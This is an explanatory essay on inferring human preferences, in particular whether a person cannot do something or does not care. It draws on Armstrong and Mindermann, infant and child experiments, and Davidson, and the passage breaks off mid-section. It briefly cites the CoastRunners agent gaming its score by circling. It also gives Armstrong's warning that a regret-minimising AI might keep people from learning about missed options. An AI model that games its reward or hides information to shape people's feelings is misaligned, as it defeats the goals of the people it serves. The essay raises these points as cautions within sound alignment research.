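# How words and questions help an AI tell what people cannot do from what they do not care about

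## Why can behaviour alone not show whether a person is unable or does not care?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do and say. It matters in artificial intelligence because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs a goal, and engineers who write that goal by hand sometimes get it wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an AI agent never finished the course because a bug let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles.

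The alternative is to let the system learn the aim from people. It represents the aim as a *reward function*, which expresses in numbers how much a person values each outcome or feature of an outcome. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of an outcome, such as price or distance from a laptop. If a feature matters to the person, it has a weight in the reward function, which is positive if they want more of it and negative if they want less. The system often learns from *demonstrations*, which are examples of the task that a person performs for it. Researchers call inferring a reward function from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

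Copying a person's behaviour is sometimes enough, but it reproduces their failures along with their successes, and it may not work when the surroundings change. A system that identifies what the person was trying to do can in principle do it better than they did, or do it somewhere else.

That hope depends on interpreting failures correctly. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The teacher keeps the cup upright and avoids collisions, but the cup's distance from a nearby laptop varies from run to run. The teacher may not care about the laptop, or may care a good deal but be unable to mind the tilt, the obstacles and the laptop all at once. The robot gets the same runs in both cases. If it takes the variation to mean that the teacher doesn't care, it will later carry coffee uncomfortably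 close to the laptop.

### Indifference and incapacity

*Indifference* means that a feature has no weight in the person's reward function. Someone who takes whichever mug is nearest is indifferent to the colour of mugs.

*Incapacity* covers cases in which a person values something but fails to bring it about. The most visible kind is physical, as when a woman with arthritis wants pickles but cannot open the jar. Lack of skill is similar, as when a father wants his daughter's plaits to be even but cannot braid them evenly. Inattention is different because the person is able to do the thing. For example, a man means to post a letter but walks past the postbox thinking about work. Incapacity can also come from ignorance or weak self-control. A traveller eats a bad sandwich at the station because she does not know about the good bakery behind it, and a student who wants to be asleep by eleven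 is still watching videos at one.

Someone who does not care can behave just as each of these people does. Somebody who dislikes pickles also leaves the jar shut, and somebody who dislikes bread also walks past the bakery. Help that the first person needs would be useless or annoying to the second. People who are unable also need different kinds of help. The jar calls for a strong grip, the letter for a reminder, and the traveller needs a piece of information. The student is the most difficult case, because one can always reply that at one in the morning she simply prefers videos to sleep, and deciding which of her two wishes should count takes some argument.

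### The noisily rational model

An observer who assumed that people always do what is best by their own lights would have no room for incapacity at all. Most work in inverse reinforcement learning therefore allows for mistakes, and the usual way of doing so is the *noisily rational* model (also "Boltzmann-rational", after the physicist whose formula it resembles). The probability of a behaviour is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

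P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The *rationality parameter*, β, measures how reliably behaviour follows the reward function. Suppose a person has two options, and one is worth one point more to her than the other. With β at 0, she picks the better one half the time, so her choices don't depend on the reward function. With β at 1 she picks it 73% of the time, and with β at 3, 95%. For any β above zero, mistakes that lose more points are rarer. To infer the reward function from behaviour, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the formula. The more likely a candidate reward function made the observed behaviour, the more probability it gains.

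The noisily rational model treats error as random scatter around what the person wants, but much human error is systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. The man with the letter may walk past the postbox every day for a week even though he wants to send the letter, and an observer using the model will conclude that he does not.

The algebra also creates a problem, though it does not always do harm. The reward of a trajectory τ (one complete run of the task) can be written as a weighted sum of its features, θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …, where φ₁ is the amount of the first feature and θ₁ is its weight. A single β for the whole task multiplies every weight, so doubling β and halving all the weights leaves every probability unchanged. The observer therefore can never learn β and the weights separately, but it can still learn the ratios between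 the weights. If laptop distance counts half as much as cup tilt, for example, the observer can learn this from the data, and a robot needs only these ratios to choose between routes.

Merker and colleagues replace the single β with one for each feature, because a person can attend closely to the tilt of the cup and hardly at all to the laptop:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Now the demonstrations cannot reveal the ratios either. The formula multiplies the weight of the laptop feature by a β specific to that feature, so the demonstrations can reveal only the product. A product of 2 fits a weight of 1 with a β of 2, but it fits a weight of 4 with a β of one half equally well, and in that case the person cares four times as much and shows it a quarter as reliably. Since β cannot be negative, a nonzero product still shows that the person cares about the feature, and its sign shows in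 which direction.

Suppose a teacher takes two routes equally often, and the routes differ only in that one passes a little farther from a laptop. The teacher may not care about the laptop (a weight of zero), however attentive they are, or may not be paying attention (a β of zero), however much they care. Either makes the product of the weight and β zero, so the demonstrations fit both explanations equally well. In practice, the two explanations become hard to tell apart before the product reaches exactly zero, because a handful of demonstrations gives only a rough estimate of it.

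In this model, β can be low for several reasons. Merker and colleagues let it fall towards zero when the teacher is under mental load or is balancing several aims, and also when a feature never varies in the training set-up (if the laptop always sits in a far corner, nobody can show how to treat it). They add that existing methods assume complete demonstrations and so take inconsistent behaviour as a sign of low weight, which in effect means treating every doubtful case as indifference.

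### Maria's plates

A smaller example makes the same difficulty visible in plain arithmetic. Maria puts the plates away every evening, either in a high cupboard or on a low shelf. The probability that she uses the high cupboard is

1 / (1 + exp(−(value − effort)))

Here *value* is how much she wants the plates in the high cupboard, and *effort* is how hard it is for her to lift them there. This is the noisily rational model again, with β set to 1 and two options. The high cupboard is worth value minus effort, and the low shelf is always worth zero.

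Suppose Maria does not care where the plates go and finds reaching up a mild nuisance, so using the high cupboard has a value of 0 and an effort of 2. The probability that she puts the plates there is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 0.119, about twelve evenings in a hundred. Now suppose she would much rather have the plates in the high cupboard but has a bad shoulder, so the value is 2 and the effort is 4. Value minus effort is still −2, so the probability is still 0.119.

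Watching for longer does not help. If Maria uses the high cupboard on k evenings out of n, the probability of that record is 0.119 to the power k times 0.881 to the power n − k, whichever story is true. By Bayes' rule, a robot that starts at even odds between the two stories is therefore still at even odds after ten evenings or ten thousand. It does learn the figure 0.119 more and more precisely, and from that the difference of −2 between value and effort, but other pairs, such as value 5 and effort 7, have the same difference.

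The difference between value and effort is enough to predict what Maria will do, but not to help her. The effort comes from her shoulder, so a robot that can reach the cupboard easily needs to know only the value. If the value is 2, the robot should put the plates up, and Maria gets something she wants and seldom has. If the value is 0, putting them up does nothing for her, and she has to reach for them at the next meal. A robot that merely imitated her would use the low shelf 88% of the time in both cases, even though in the first case she uses it that often only because of her bad shoulder.

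The psychology paper *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014) also defines the utility of an action as the reward of the state it leads to minus the cost of the action. It notes that if Sally jumps over a wall to get a cookie, we learn only that the cookie was worth more to her than the effort. She may love cookies, or she may like them only moderately but be a good jumper with nothing better to do.

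An observer could change the situation and watch again, for example by putting a stool under Maria's cupboard. Suppose the stool removes the effort completely. If Maria does not care, she will now use the high cupboard half the time, and if she has a bad shoulder, she will use it 88% of the time, so a few weeks of watching would separate the two cases. But if the stool reduces the effort by only 2, the Maria who does not care has value 0 and effort 0, the Maria with the bad shoulder has value 2 and effort 2, and both use the high cupboard half the time. To tell the cases apart, the observer must know how much effort remains, and that depends on Maria's capacities, which are what the observer is trying to find out. Even if no effort remains, a rate of one half could also mean that Maria wants the plates up high but is on the phone every evening and pays no attention to where she puts them,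 which is the case of zero β again.

### When more watching does help

Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are much milder than Maria's. Armstrong and Mindermann take two of them from earlier work by Amin and Singh. One is permanent but harmless, and concerns how the reward function is represented. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which behaviour is best, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which day was warmest.

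The other ambiguity comes from having seen too little. If a shopper always buys apples at the nearest stall, which is also the cheapest, an observer cannot tell whether she cares about walking less or spending less. Watching her on a day when the cheapest stall is at the far end of the market would show which. In theory, an observer who could see a person's optimal behaviour in every possible arrangement of the world could remove this ambiguity. The laptop in the far corner is partly a case of this, so moving the laptop around would help.

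Watching the shopper on another market day helps only because the observer assumes that she acts well on her preferences. Without that assumption, her going to the near stall again could mean that she dislikes walking, that she never looked at the prices, or that she looked and could not work out which was lower. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that not knowing how rational a person is creates a separate and worse kind of ambiguity, which observing the person in more tasks does not necessarily remove.

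### Any reward function fits any behaviour

A *planner* is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's limits and errors. Formally, it is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a *policy* π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. An explanation of a person is a pair (p, R), and the pair fits if p(R) = π. Indifference is part of R, while a bad shoulder, wandering attention and missing knowledge are part of p.

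Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the person's entire policy and exactly how the environment works. The observer can then predict every action, so further watching would teach it nothing. They prove that even then, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

The proof is a single step. Define a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always returns π. Then p(R) = π for every R. Maria's behaviour, down to the last plate, is compatible with her wanting the plates high, with her wanting them low, and with a lifelong wish to smash them all which she is hopeless at acting on. (The theorem is about policies without chance in them, but the formalism can imitate random-looking ones like hers.)

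Three pairs of this sort deserve attention because they are so easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless. Maria wants nothing at all, and this is just how she moves.
- The reward function gives 1 to whatever Maria does in each situation and 0 to anything else, and the planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward. Maria wants exactly what she does, every time, and has never made a mistake.
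- The reward function is the negative of the one just described, and the planner takes the *lowest* immediate reward. Maria detests everything she does and always picks the worst option open to her.

The zero reward function and the greedy planner are the main concerns when judging whether a person is unable or does not care. The zero reward function makes every failure look like indifference, while the greedy planner makes it look intended, as if the woman with arthritis wanted the jar to stay shut. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices make an assumption close to the greedy planner. Armstrong and Mindermann find that assumption often acceptable as an approximation, but warn that missing an achievable goal does not show that the person wanted to miss it.

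They also put a lower bound on the worst-case damage. *Regret* is the value that a policy loses compared with the best policy for a given reward function. Using a theorem from research on corrupted reward signals, they show that whatever an AI does in this state of ignorance, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. The bound covers all reward functions, including many that no human has ever held, so it is a poor guide to how a kitchen robot would do in practice. But it does mean that no policy is safe regardless of what the person wants.

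### Why simplicity does not help

A learner cannot rule out these pairs, even if they seem silly, by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper explains why.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question. A program that outputs any pair fitting Maria's policy, sensible or silly, needs only one more short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward function") to output the policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few short instructions also turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, for example by adding a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the policy, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation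 of Maria can be.

"About" means up to a small constant, whose size depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation of Maria takes one character to write and every other explanation is very long. The result holds for languages in which the few operations involved are short to write, and it is hard to think of an ordinary language where they are long.

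If both the planner and the reward function in the true pair are given a minus sign, the two signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. Preferring the simpler explanation therefore hardly helps an AI distinguish a person who wants something and pursues it from a person who wants the opposite and reliably acts against her own wishes.

An example in the appendix of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how opposite wishes can lead to the same action when beliefs also differ. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat it. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have judged from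 his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Watching Alice play when she knew Bob's cards would settle the matter for most of us. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but add that we would already be making very large assumptions about her when we drew that conclusion. They also suggest looking beyond her behaviour to the procedure by which she decides, which would separate the two cases if we could be sure what its parts stood for.

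Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, without proof, that the true explanation of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a learner that favours simplicity would choose a wrong explanation over the true one. Their reasons are qualitative. Human biases involve a lot of numerical detail, which a true account of the planner would have to include. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next. These are good reasons to doubt that the true explanation is simple, but they do not prove the conjecture. Even if the conjecture is false and the true pair is the simplest of all, it would be simpler than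 the degenerate pairs by no more than the small constant.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. The result still holds when simplicity depends on a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but it allows hybrids that use one of these pairs in half of all situations and another in the rest.

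Nobody would seriously explain Maria's behaviour by a planner that ignores what she wants, but her behaviour alone gives no reason to reject that explanation. People constantly judge one another's wishes and lapses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which do not come from observation.

### Infants and children draw the distinction

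There is good evidence that people start making such judgements very early. In *Unwilling versus unable* (2005), Behne, Carpenter and colleagues had a woman hand toys to infants. Sometimes she was unwilling to give the toy, and teased the child with it or played with it herself. Other times she was unable to, for instance because she dropped it by accident. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience when she was unwilling, by reaching or looking away. Six-month-olds showed no sign of treating the two cases differently. The infants had an advantage over Maria's robot, because teasing and dropping look different even when the result is the same.

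*The Naïve Utility Calculus* (2016), a review by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, proposes that children and adults understand others by assuming that people choose the actions they expect to bring the most reward relative to the effort and other drawbacks. In the terms used above, this is an assumption about the planner. It also affects moral judgement. *Not So Innocent*, a study in *Psychological Science*, found that when two characters both refuse to help, children prefer the more competent one but infer that the less competent one is nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for that character.

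Jara-Ettinger and colleagues ran the experiments closest to the plates problem, using puppets and two cardboard boxes, one short and one tall, with five- and six-year-olds at a children's museum. In the first experiment, the puppet Ernie chose a banana over a watermelon when both were on the short box. When the banana was on the tall box, which he found tiring to climb, he took the watermelon. He had chosen each fruit once, yet 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana better (the fruits were swapped for some children). In a control condition where the boxes made no difference to the effort, 7 of 16 picked the corresponding fruit, which is about chance.

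In another experiment, children had to find out whether a puppet could climb. They had a treat it loved and a treat it liked less, and decided which to put on a tall box and which on a short one. Fourteen of 16 put the favourite on the tall box. Only this arrangement tests whether the puppet can climb, because it would take its favourite from the short box either way.

In a third experiment, two puppets both took the cookie when cookie and cracker were on the short box, and both took the cracker when the cookie was on the tall box. Neither tried to climb. The experimenter had told the children that Cookie Monster preferred cookies, that Grover liked both treats equally, and that only one of the two could climb the tall box. Asked which puppet could not, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster. He had given up the treat he preferred, while Grover had lost nothing by staying on the ground. In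 a second version, with clovers and daisies and the preferences reversed, 13 of 16 chose Grover. The groups are small, but *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, a longer report by Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2015), describes the same pattern over four experiments with 96 children. Because the puppets made the same choices, the children had to rely on what the experimenter had said about each puppet's preferences.

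## What must be assumed before a person's words can settle the matter?

The children who watched Cookie Monster and Grover could work out which puppet was unable to climb because an adult had told them what each puppet liked. A robot in Maria's kitchen might get similar help from what she says. One evening, as she puts the plates on the low shelf, she says, "I wish these were up there." Most people hearing this would conclude that she wants the plates in the high cupboard and has trouble getting them there.

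### Speech is also behaviour

But saying something is an action, and the proof that any reward function fits any behaviour does not depend on what the actions are. Armstrong makes explicit in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that the policy in that proof covers what a person does in all circumstances. It therefore includes what Maria says while she stacks the plates, what she would answer if the robot asked her about them, and what she would answer if it then asked whether she meant it. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns Maria's policy returns her remarks along with her movements, so her remarks also fit any reward function.

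Each of the degenerate explanations can also explain Maria's remark. If she wants nothing, the remark is just a noise she makes while tidying, like humming. If she wants to do exactly what she does, she wanted to say those six words at that moment, and they need not have anything to do with plates. If she hates everything she does, she hated saying them and said them because she always picks the option she likes least.

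More talk therefore narrows the explanations no more than more evenings of watching did. The robot needs an assumption that links what a person says to what they want, which is one kind of *normative assumption*. Armstrong's essay *Normative assumptions* (2017) defines this as an assumption that distinguishes between two pairs, (p, R) and (p′, R′), that lead to the same policy. The observer can build the assumption into its starting probabilities or apply it as an extra update whenever it makes a certain kind of observation. The two methods are equivalent, though one is sometimes much easier to compute.

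Because nothing observable could show that such an assumption is correct, Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of what a person wants, not as a way of finding out. His *Reward learning summary* likewise describes resolving the problems with our values as closer to defining those values than to discovering them. One reader objected that he was assuming moral anti-realism, the view that there are no facts about value that could make an assumption right or wrong. The objection is fair, but it makes little difference to the robot. Even if there is a fact about what Maria wants, the robot cannot determine it from her behaviour without assuming something about how her words relate to it.

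### What Maria's remark is worth

Suppose the robot assumes that, in an evening of tidying, Maria would make her remark with probability 0.6 if she wants the plates up high and 0.05 if she does not. When she makes it, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that she wants them there by the ratio of these two numbers, which is 12. The odds were still even after ten thousand evenings of watching, and her remark raises them to 12 to 1, a probability of 0.92.

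The robot also learns about Maria's shoulder, though she never mentioned it. Her behaviour had already fixed value minus effort at −2. If the value is 2, the effort must be 4, so the robot becomes 92% sure that she wants the plates up high and that lifting them is hard for her.

People also say such things to fill a silence. Suppose that 40% of Maria's talk is mere conversation, in which she makes the remark 30% of the time whatever she wants. The two probabilities are now:

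P(remark, if she wants it) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48

P(remark, if she does not) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.15

The ratio falls to 3.2, and the probability that she wants the plates up high falls to 0.76. Most of the drop comes from the second line, where small talk makes a Maria who does not care three times as likely to make the remark.

If Maria says it again the next evening, the robot must also make an assumption about how her small talk on the two evenings is related. If each evening's small talk is independent of the last, two remarks give odds of 3.2 squared, or about 10 to 1. But the 40% may instead be the chance that Maria is someone whose every remark about the kitchen is small talk. Her two remarks would then have a common cause, and the odds would be only 6.7 to 1.

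The robot cannot get the figures 0.6 and 0.05 just by listening to people. It can count how often they make such remarks, but to learn how often they make them *when they want the thing*, it would already have to know who wants it. A second robot, which assumes that people tend to say the opposite of what they want, would swap the two numbers. Starting from even odds, it would hear the same remark and move to 12 to 1 against the person wanting the thing. Both robots gave the remark a probability of 0.325 beforehand, so hearing it is no evidence about which robot's assumption is right.

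### The sword and the iPhone

Armstrong's example in *Normative assumptions* is regret. People often say they regret how something turned out, and he asks what follows if an AI assumes these statements are accurate.

A man has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. He then says either that he is happy with his gift or that he is unhappy with it. Armstrong treats the words as pure sounds that the man may like or dislike making, and gives the man's reward function four constants, here called a, b, c and d:

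- a is the extra reward from getting the sword and not the phone.
- b is the extra reward from saying "happy" and not "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- c is a further reward for saying "happy" when he has the sword.
- d is a further reward for saying "happy" when he has the phone.

Any of them can be negative. The man says "happy" when he gets the sword and "unhappy" when he gets the phone. Armstrong allows two planners, a fully rational one that always picks the best option and a fully anti-rational one that always picks the worst.

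Suppose the man is rational. When he has the sword, he gains b + c by saying "happy", and he does say it, so b + c cannot be negative. When he has the phone, he would gain b + d by saying "happy", but he says "unhappy", so b + d cannot be positive. If he is anti-rational, both conditions are reversed. The constant a appears in neither condition because he receives the gift at random before he speaks.

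| Planner | What fits his words alone | What fits if his regret is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | b + c ≥ 0 and b + d ≤ 0, with any a | The same, but with a ≥ 0 |
| Anti-rational | b + c ≤ 0 and b + d ≥ 0, with any a | The same, but with a ≥ 0 |

We can't tell from his words which gift he prefers until we make the assumption. The only explanations left are then ones in which he values the sword at least as much as the phone.

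The anti-rational man has still not been ruled out, though. Suppose a = 5, b = 0, c = −1 and d = 1. This man wants the sword, but he would like to lie about it by sounding unhappy when he gets it and happy when he gets the phone. Because he always picks the worst option, he fails at the lie and tells the truth both times. This doesn't matter to someone choosing his next birthday present, since the sword is the right choice under both explanations. But it matters to an AI deciding whether to trust his choices in a shop, and the AI cannot yet tell which explanation is correct.

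Armstrong next lets the man act before the draw in ways that raise or lower his chance of getting the sword. The man looks rational if he tries to get the sword and afterwards says he wanted it, and anti-rational if he steers away from it and then regrets not having it. The assumption about regret makes these conclusions possible, because it fixes the sign of a and so rules out reversing the planner and the reward function together.

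Because there are now two decisions to explain, the possible planners include some that are good at one and bad at the other. One of these gets the man his sword efficiently but makes him fail at lying. It takes longer to describe than a planner that chooses well throughout, and the simpler rule covers all the many variants of the experiment. A preference for simplicity was useless when behaviour was the only evidence, but it now favours the ordinary reading that he wants the sword, pursues it and says so.

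This success depends on the short list of planners. The planner that ignores the reward function and returns the man's policy also fits a reward function in which a is positive, and that pair is still about as simple as any. So the assumption settles what he wants where he has expressed regret, but not elsewhere. To learn what he wants elsewhere, the AI would also have to assume that his planner responds to his wants at all.

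Armstrong also worries that the sincerity of stated regret depends on whether the man is speaking in private, or to a beloved but formal relative who has just given him the present, or is really talking about some other gift. A rule that lists all these circumstances is no longer simple, but without the list an AI must again separate complicated biases from complicated values. One reader imagined a person with a "hyperregret disorder", who regrets every choice and whose regret is therefore uninformative. Armstrong warns that unless regret is balanced with other assumptions, the result will be an AI that merely minimises regret, which it might do by keeping people from hearing about the options they missed.

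### Asking which statements to believe

The AI could learn when regret is sincere by asking the man, or people who know him, about his statements. For example, it could ask whether he was likely to have meant it when he thanked his grandmother. Armstrong suggests such questions and calls them meta-questions. If the answers are correct, the AI learns in detail when to believe what people say and can rule out many more explanations.

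But the answers are also statements. Someone who says "I am not racist" may add that he was telling the truth, but a listener who doubted the first claim has little reason to believe the second. A database of statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths has the same weakness. If different people do the speaking and the labelling, the AI uses one group's biases to judge another's. Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

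A further question can still be useful despite the regress. Suppose the robot asks Maria whether she meant what she said about the plates, and she says yes. If she would say yes 95% of the time when she wants them up high, and half the time, out of politeness, when she doesn't, the odds that she wants them up high rise from 3.2 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The robot has learned something, but only by assuming two more probabilities, and asking whether that answer was sincere would require another two.

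Armstrong has several replies, each of which stops the regress by making an assumption at a chosen point. One is to assume that the answers to meta-questions are correct. Another is to look for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. He also suggests that researchers first identify the main emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, train an AI to recognise these, and only then let it interpret people's answers and ask its own questions. He concedes that the labels for this training also come from human answers. He suspects that this order would be more stable than giving an AI a mass of statements and leaving it to find its own categories, but offers no experiment to support this.

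In *Using lying to detect human values* (2018), Armstrong replies by proposing to train an AI to detect lies about facts and then apply it to what people say about their values. People who claim values they plainly do not have often grimace and hesitate, much as they do when they lie about facts. Armstrong explains this by suggesting that people carry a model of their own values, so their values feel to them like facts. Researchers can check facts for themselves. If a man says there is no letter in his pocket, they can look, so the training labels need not come from asking anyone. The regress ends with the assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

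Even a perfect lie detector would miss honest mistakes. A reader of the essay said that most people he had seen claim values they lacked were not lying. They sincerely believed that they were kind or loved animals, and overlooked how they behaved. Maria could be just as sincere about the cupboard and still be wrong, if she likes the idea of a tidy kitchen more than she would like having one.

### Which influences count as errors

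Armstrong looks for people's shared assumptions in cases where they agree that someone has made a mistake. His favourite is the experiment in which social security numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Almost everyone calls this a bias, and nobody argues that people value paying prices close to a number they have just heard.

Armstrong then varies the case. In one version, the seller insults some customers and compliments others, and the insulted ones offer less. In another, customers know that the whole exchange, including the insult and their response, will be broadcast to the world. In each version, one detail unrelated to the chocolate's quality changes the price. Armstrong regards the random number as producing a bias and the public insult as producing perfectly rational behaviour, with the private insult somewhere in between.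 *Three anchorings* also includes a case where the chocolate is delicious in one batch and disgusting in the other, and here he expects nearly everyone to see a preference. Apart from the random-number case, these are thought experiments, and Armstrong is predicting their results.

Suppose the customer pays £3 in one condition and £1 in the other, whichever detail is varied. An observer who saw only the prices could not tell which differences were errors. People tell them apart by judging what ought to matter to a buyer. They think a person can care about pride and reputation but not about a stray number. Armstrong suggests that much of what we call rationality is a theory of what does not matter, since consistency requires people to make the same choice only in situations that are alike in every relevant way.

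The same judgement applies in the kitchen. If Maria uses the low shelf whenever the radio is on, most people would call it distraction. If she uses it whenever her small grandson is visiting, they would suppose she wants him to be able to reach the plates, even though the two patterns could have identical statistics.

What a person says after learning what influenced their decision is useful evidence here. Someone who hears that a random number raised his offer will probably want to revise it, while someone who hears that an insult lowered his offer may well say "good". Hammond describes a related proposal in economics by Itzhak Gilboa, who would redefine rationality by applying regret to its axioms. An AI using this test has to trust what people say after the explanation more than what they did before it. This is another normative assumption, though most people would accept it.

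### Sen on choice and Davidson on interpretation

Economists and philosophers have long argued about this. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the theory of revealed preference, choice is the basic concept, and a preference ordering only represents choices formally, without reference to any motive. On that view, choosing the low shelf means that Maria prefers it, and there is nothing further to ask.

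The economist Amartya Sen attacked this view in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), arguing that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning what people want by talking to them and underestimated the difficulty of inferring it from their choices. *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2006) credits him with the point that satisfying a preference revealed by choice need not make the person better off. He also argued, in a point that *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* develops, that the word "reveal" presupposes a state of mind for the behaviour to reveal. The behaviour may or may not express that state, because people can act strategically, sometimes to hide what they prefer. A guest may take the smaller slice of cake to seem polite. The usual complaint about words, that people can use them to mislead, therefore applies to choices too, and an observer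 who trusts only choices has also made a normative assumption.

The philosopher Donald Davidson worked on a different problem, how to interpret a speaker without already knowing what she believes, wants or means. Suppose Maria says, "They're safer up there," and the robot does not know whether "up there" means the cupboard or the attic. It could work out what she meant if it knew which place she believed was safer, and it could work out what she believed if it knew which place she meant. Her desires are a further unknown. Davidson observes in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* that a choice depends both on how much a person values the possible outcomes and on how likely she thinks they are. He denies that belief, desire or meaning can be analysed in terms of the other two, so the interpreter has to work out all three together.

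Davidson breaks into the circle by holding one factor steady while studying another. The *principle of charity* makes this possible. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe it in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter assumes that, other things being equal, the speaker's beliefs are largely true. When Maria says that the kettle is hot or that the shelf is full, the robot can check the kettle or the shelf and so learn what her words mean. It can then use those meanings to interpret what she says about matters it cannot check.

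Charity resembles a normative assumption, but for Davidson it is a necessary part of interpreting anyone. This is a reason to dismiss the more bizarre explanations of Maria, because a creature whose every true statement was a bungled lie would hardly count as a speaker with beliefs. But charity applies to everything a person says taken together, so it does not show whether one remark about plates was small talk. A meeting with the philosopher Stig Kanger led Davidson to modify his theory, but Rabinowicz finds in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* that it still faces serious difficulties.

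### Is a modest assumption enough?

Perhaps the robot can manage with a weaker assumption than any of these theories, that most of what people sincerely say about their wants is roughly true. We can test this with Maria's numbers. If she means 90% of what she says, and the rest is small talk of the kind described above, her remark is worth 7.6 to 1. If she means half, it is worth 2.6 to 1, and if she means a fifth, 1.4 to 1. So the robot does not need to know the exact share to reach the right conclusion. If she means most of what she says, a single remark is worth at least 2.6 to 1, and three independent remarks would bring the odds to about 17 to 1.

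The calculation assumes that small talk is neutral, meaning that Maria makes the remark equally often in conversation whether or not she wants the plates moved. It also assumes that there is enough sincere talk of the relevant kind. Suppose her daughter fitted the cupboard and is standing in the kitchen, so Maria would praise it either way. Her remarks then carry no information, however many she makes. If the robot kept multiplying by 3.2, it would reach about 105 to 1 after four remarks, when it should still be at even odds. Hearing more remarks helps the robot when insincerity is random, but increases its error when the insincerity has a cause that the robot has left out.

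Readers of Armstrong's essay argued with him about whether a few obvious assumptions would be enough in general. One said that he had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. He thought this ruled out several of the absurd reward functions, and that a large collection of such examples would rule out most of the dangerous ones. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but replied that there are very many others, many of them simpler than the true one. He added that nobody had stated the supposedly obvious assumptions in enough detail to make inverse reinforcement learning work.

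They were partly talking about different tasks. Armstrong wants a person's whole reward function, for an AI that might act on it with great power and in unfamiliar situations. Assuming that "most statements are roughly true" is far too little for that, since people have never said anything about most of the situations such an AI could bring about. The kitchen robot only has to choose between two explanations, and a person in the room has an opinion. The same assumption is enough for the robot, provided that it considers who is listening and that Maria knows her own preferences about plates. Experiments are needed to find out how accurately people report what matters to them.

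Combining the assumption about words with one about competence also helps. A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes giving more prior probability to planners that would earn a high average reward across many randomly chosen reward functions, because creatures with such planners are more likely to exist. This would count heavily against the anti-rational man and against the planner that ignores what its owner wants. Used alone, though, it would favour perfect planners and so tend to treat every lapse as a choice. Another participant in the discussion of Armstrong's essay gave the extreme case of people whose actions make a dystopia more likely in some way they do not understand. An AI that assumed they were good at getting what they want might infer that they wanted the dystopia. If it also gave some weight to what people say, their protests would be evidence that they did not.

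## How does an instruction reveal what matters to the speaker?

The robot could weigh Maria's remark about the plates only because somebody had given it the probabilities that she would make it. A theory of why people choose their words can provide these probabilities for many remarks at once. Such a theory is still a normative assumption, but listeners seem to make it about speakers all the time.

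The same theory lets a robot learn from an instruction as well as obey it. Suppose Maria says, "Put the blue plates in the high cupboard." A robot that only obeys will move the blue plates, but it won't know where to put the bowls she washes tomorrow. To work that out, it must consider why she gave the instruction. She may want all her crockery up high, or she may want only the blue plates out of her grandson's reach. Saying "the blue plates" when she could have said "the plates" suggests the second reason.

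### From literal meaning to intended meaning

A *pragmatic listener* is a model that interprets an utterance by inferring why the speaker chose it over the alternatives. Researchers usually build one with the Rational Speech Act framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the framework in detail. Let u be the utterance and w the state of the world, which the speaker knows and the listener doesn't.

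The framework starts with a *literal listener*, who knows only what words mean and rules out every state in which the utterance is false:

P_literal(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true of w, and 0 otherwise

Next comes a *speaker*, who wants this listener to arrive at the truth without too much effort:

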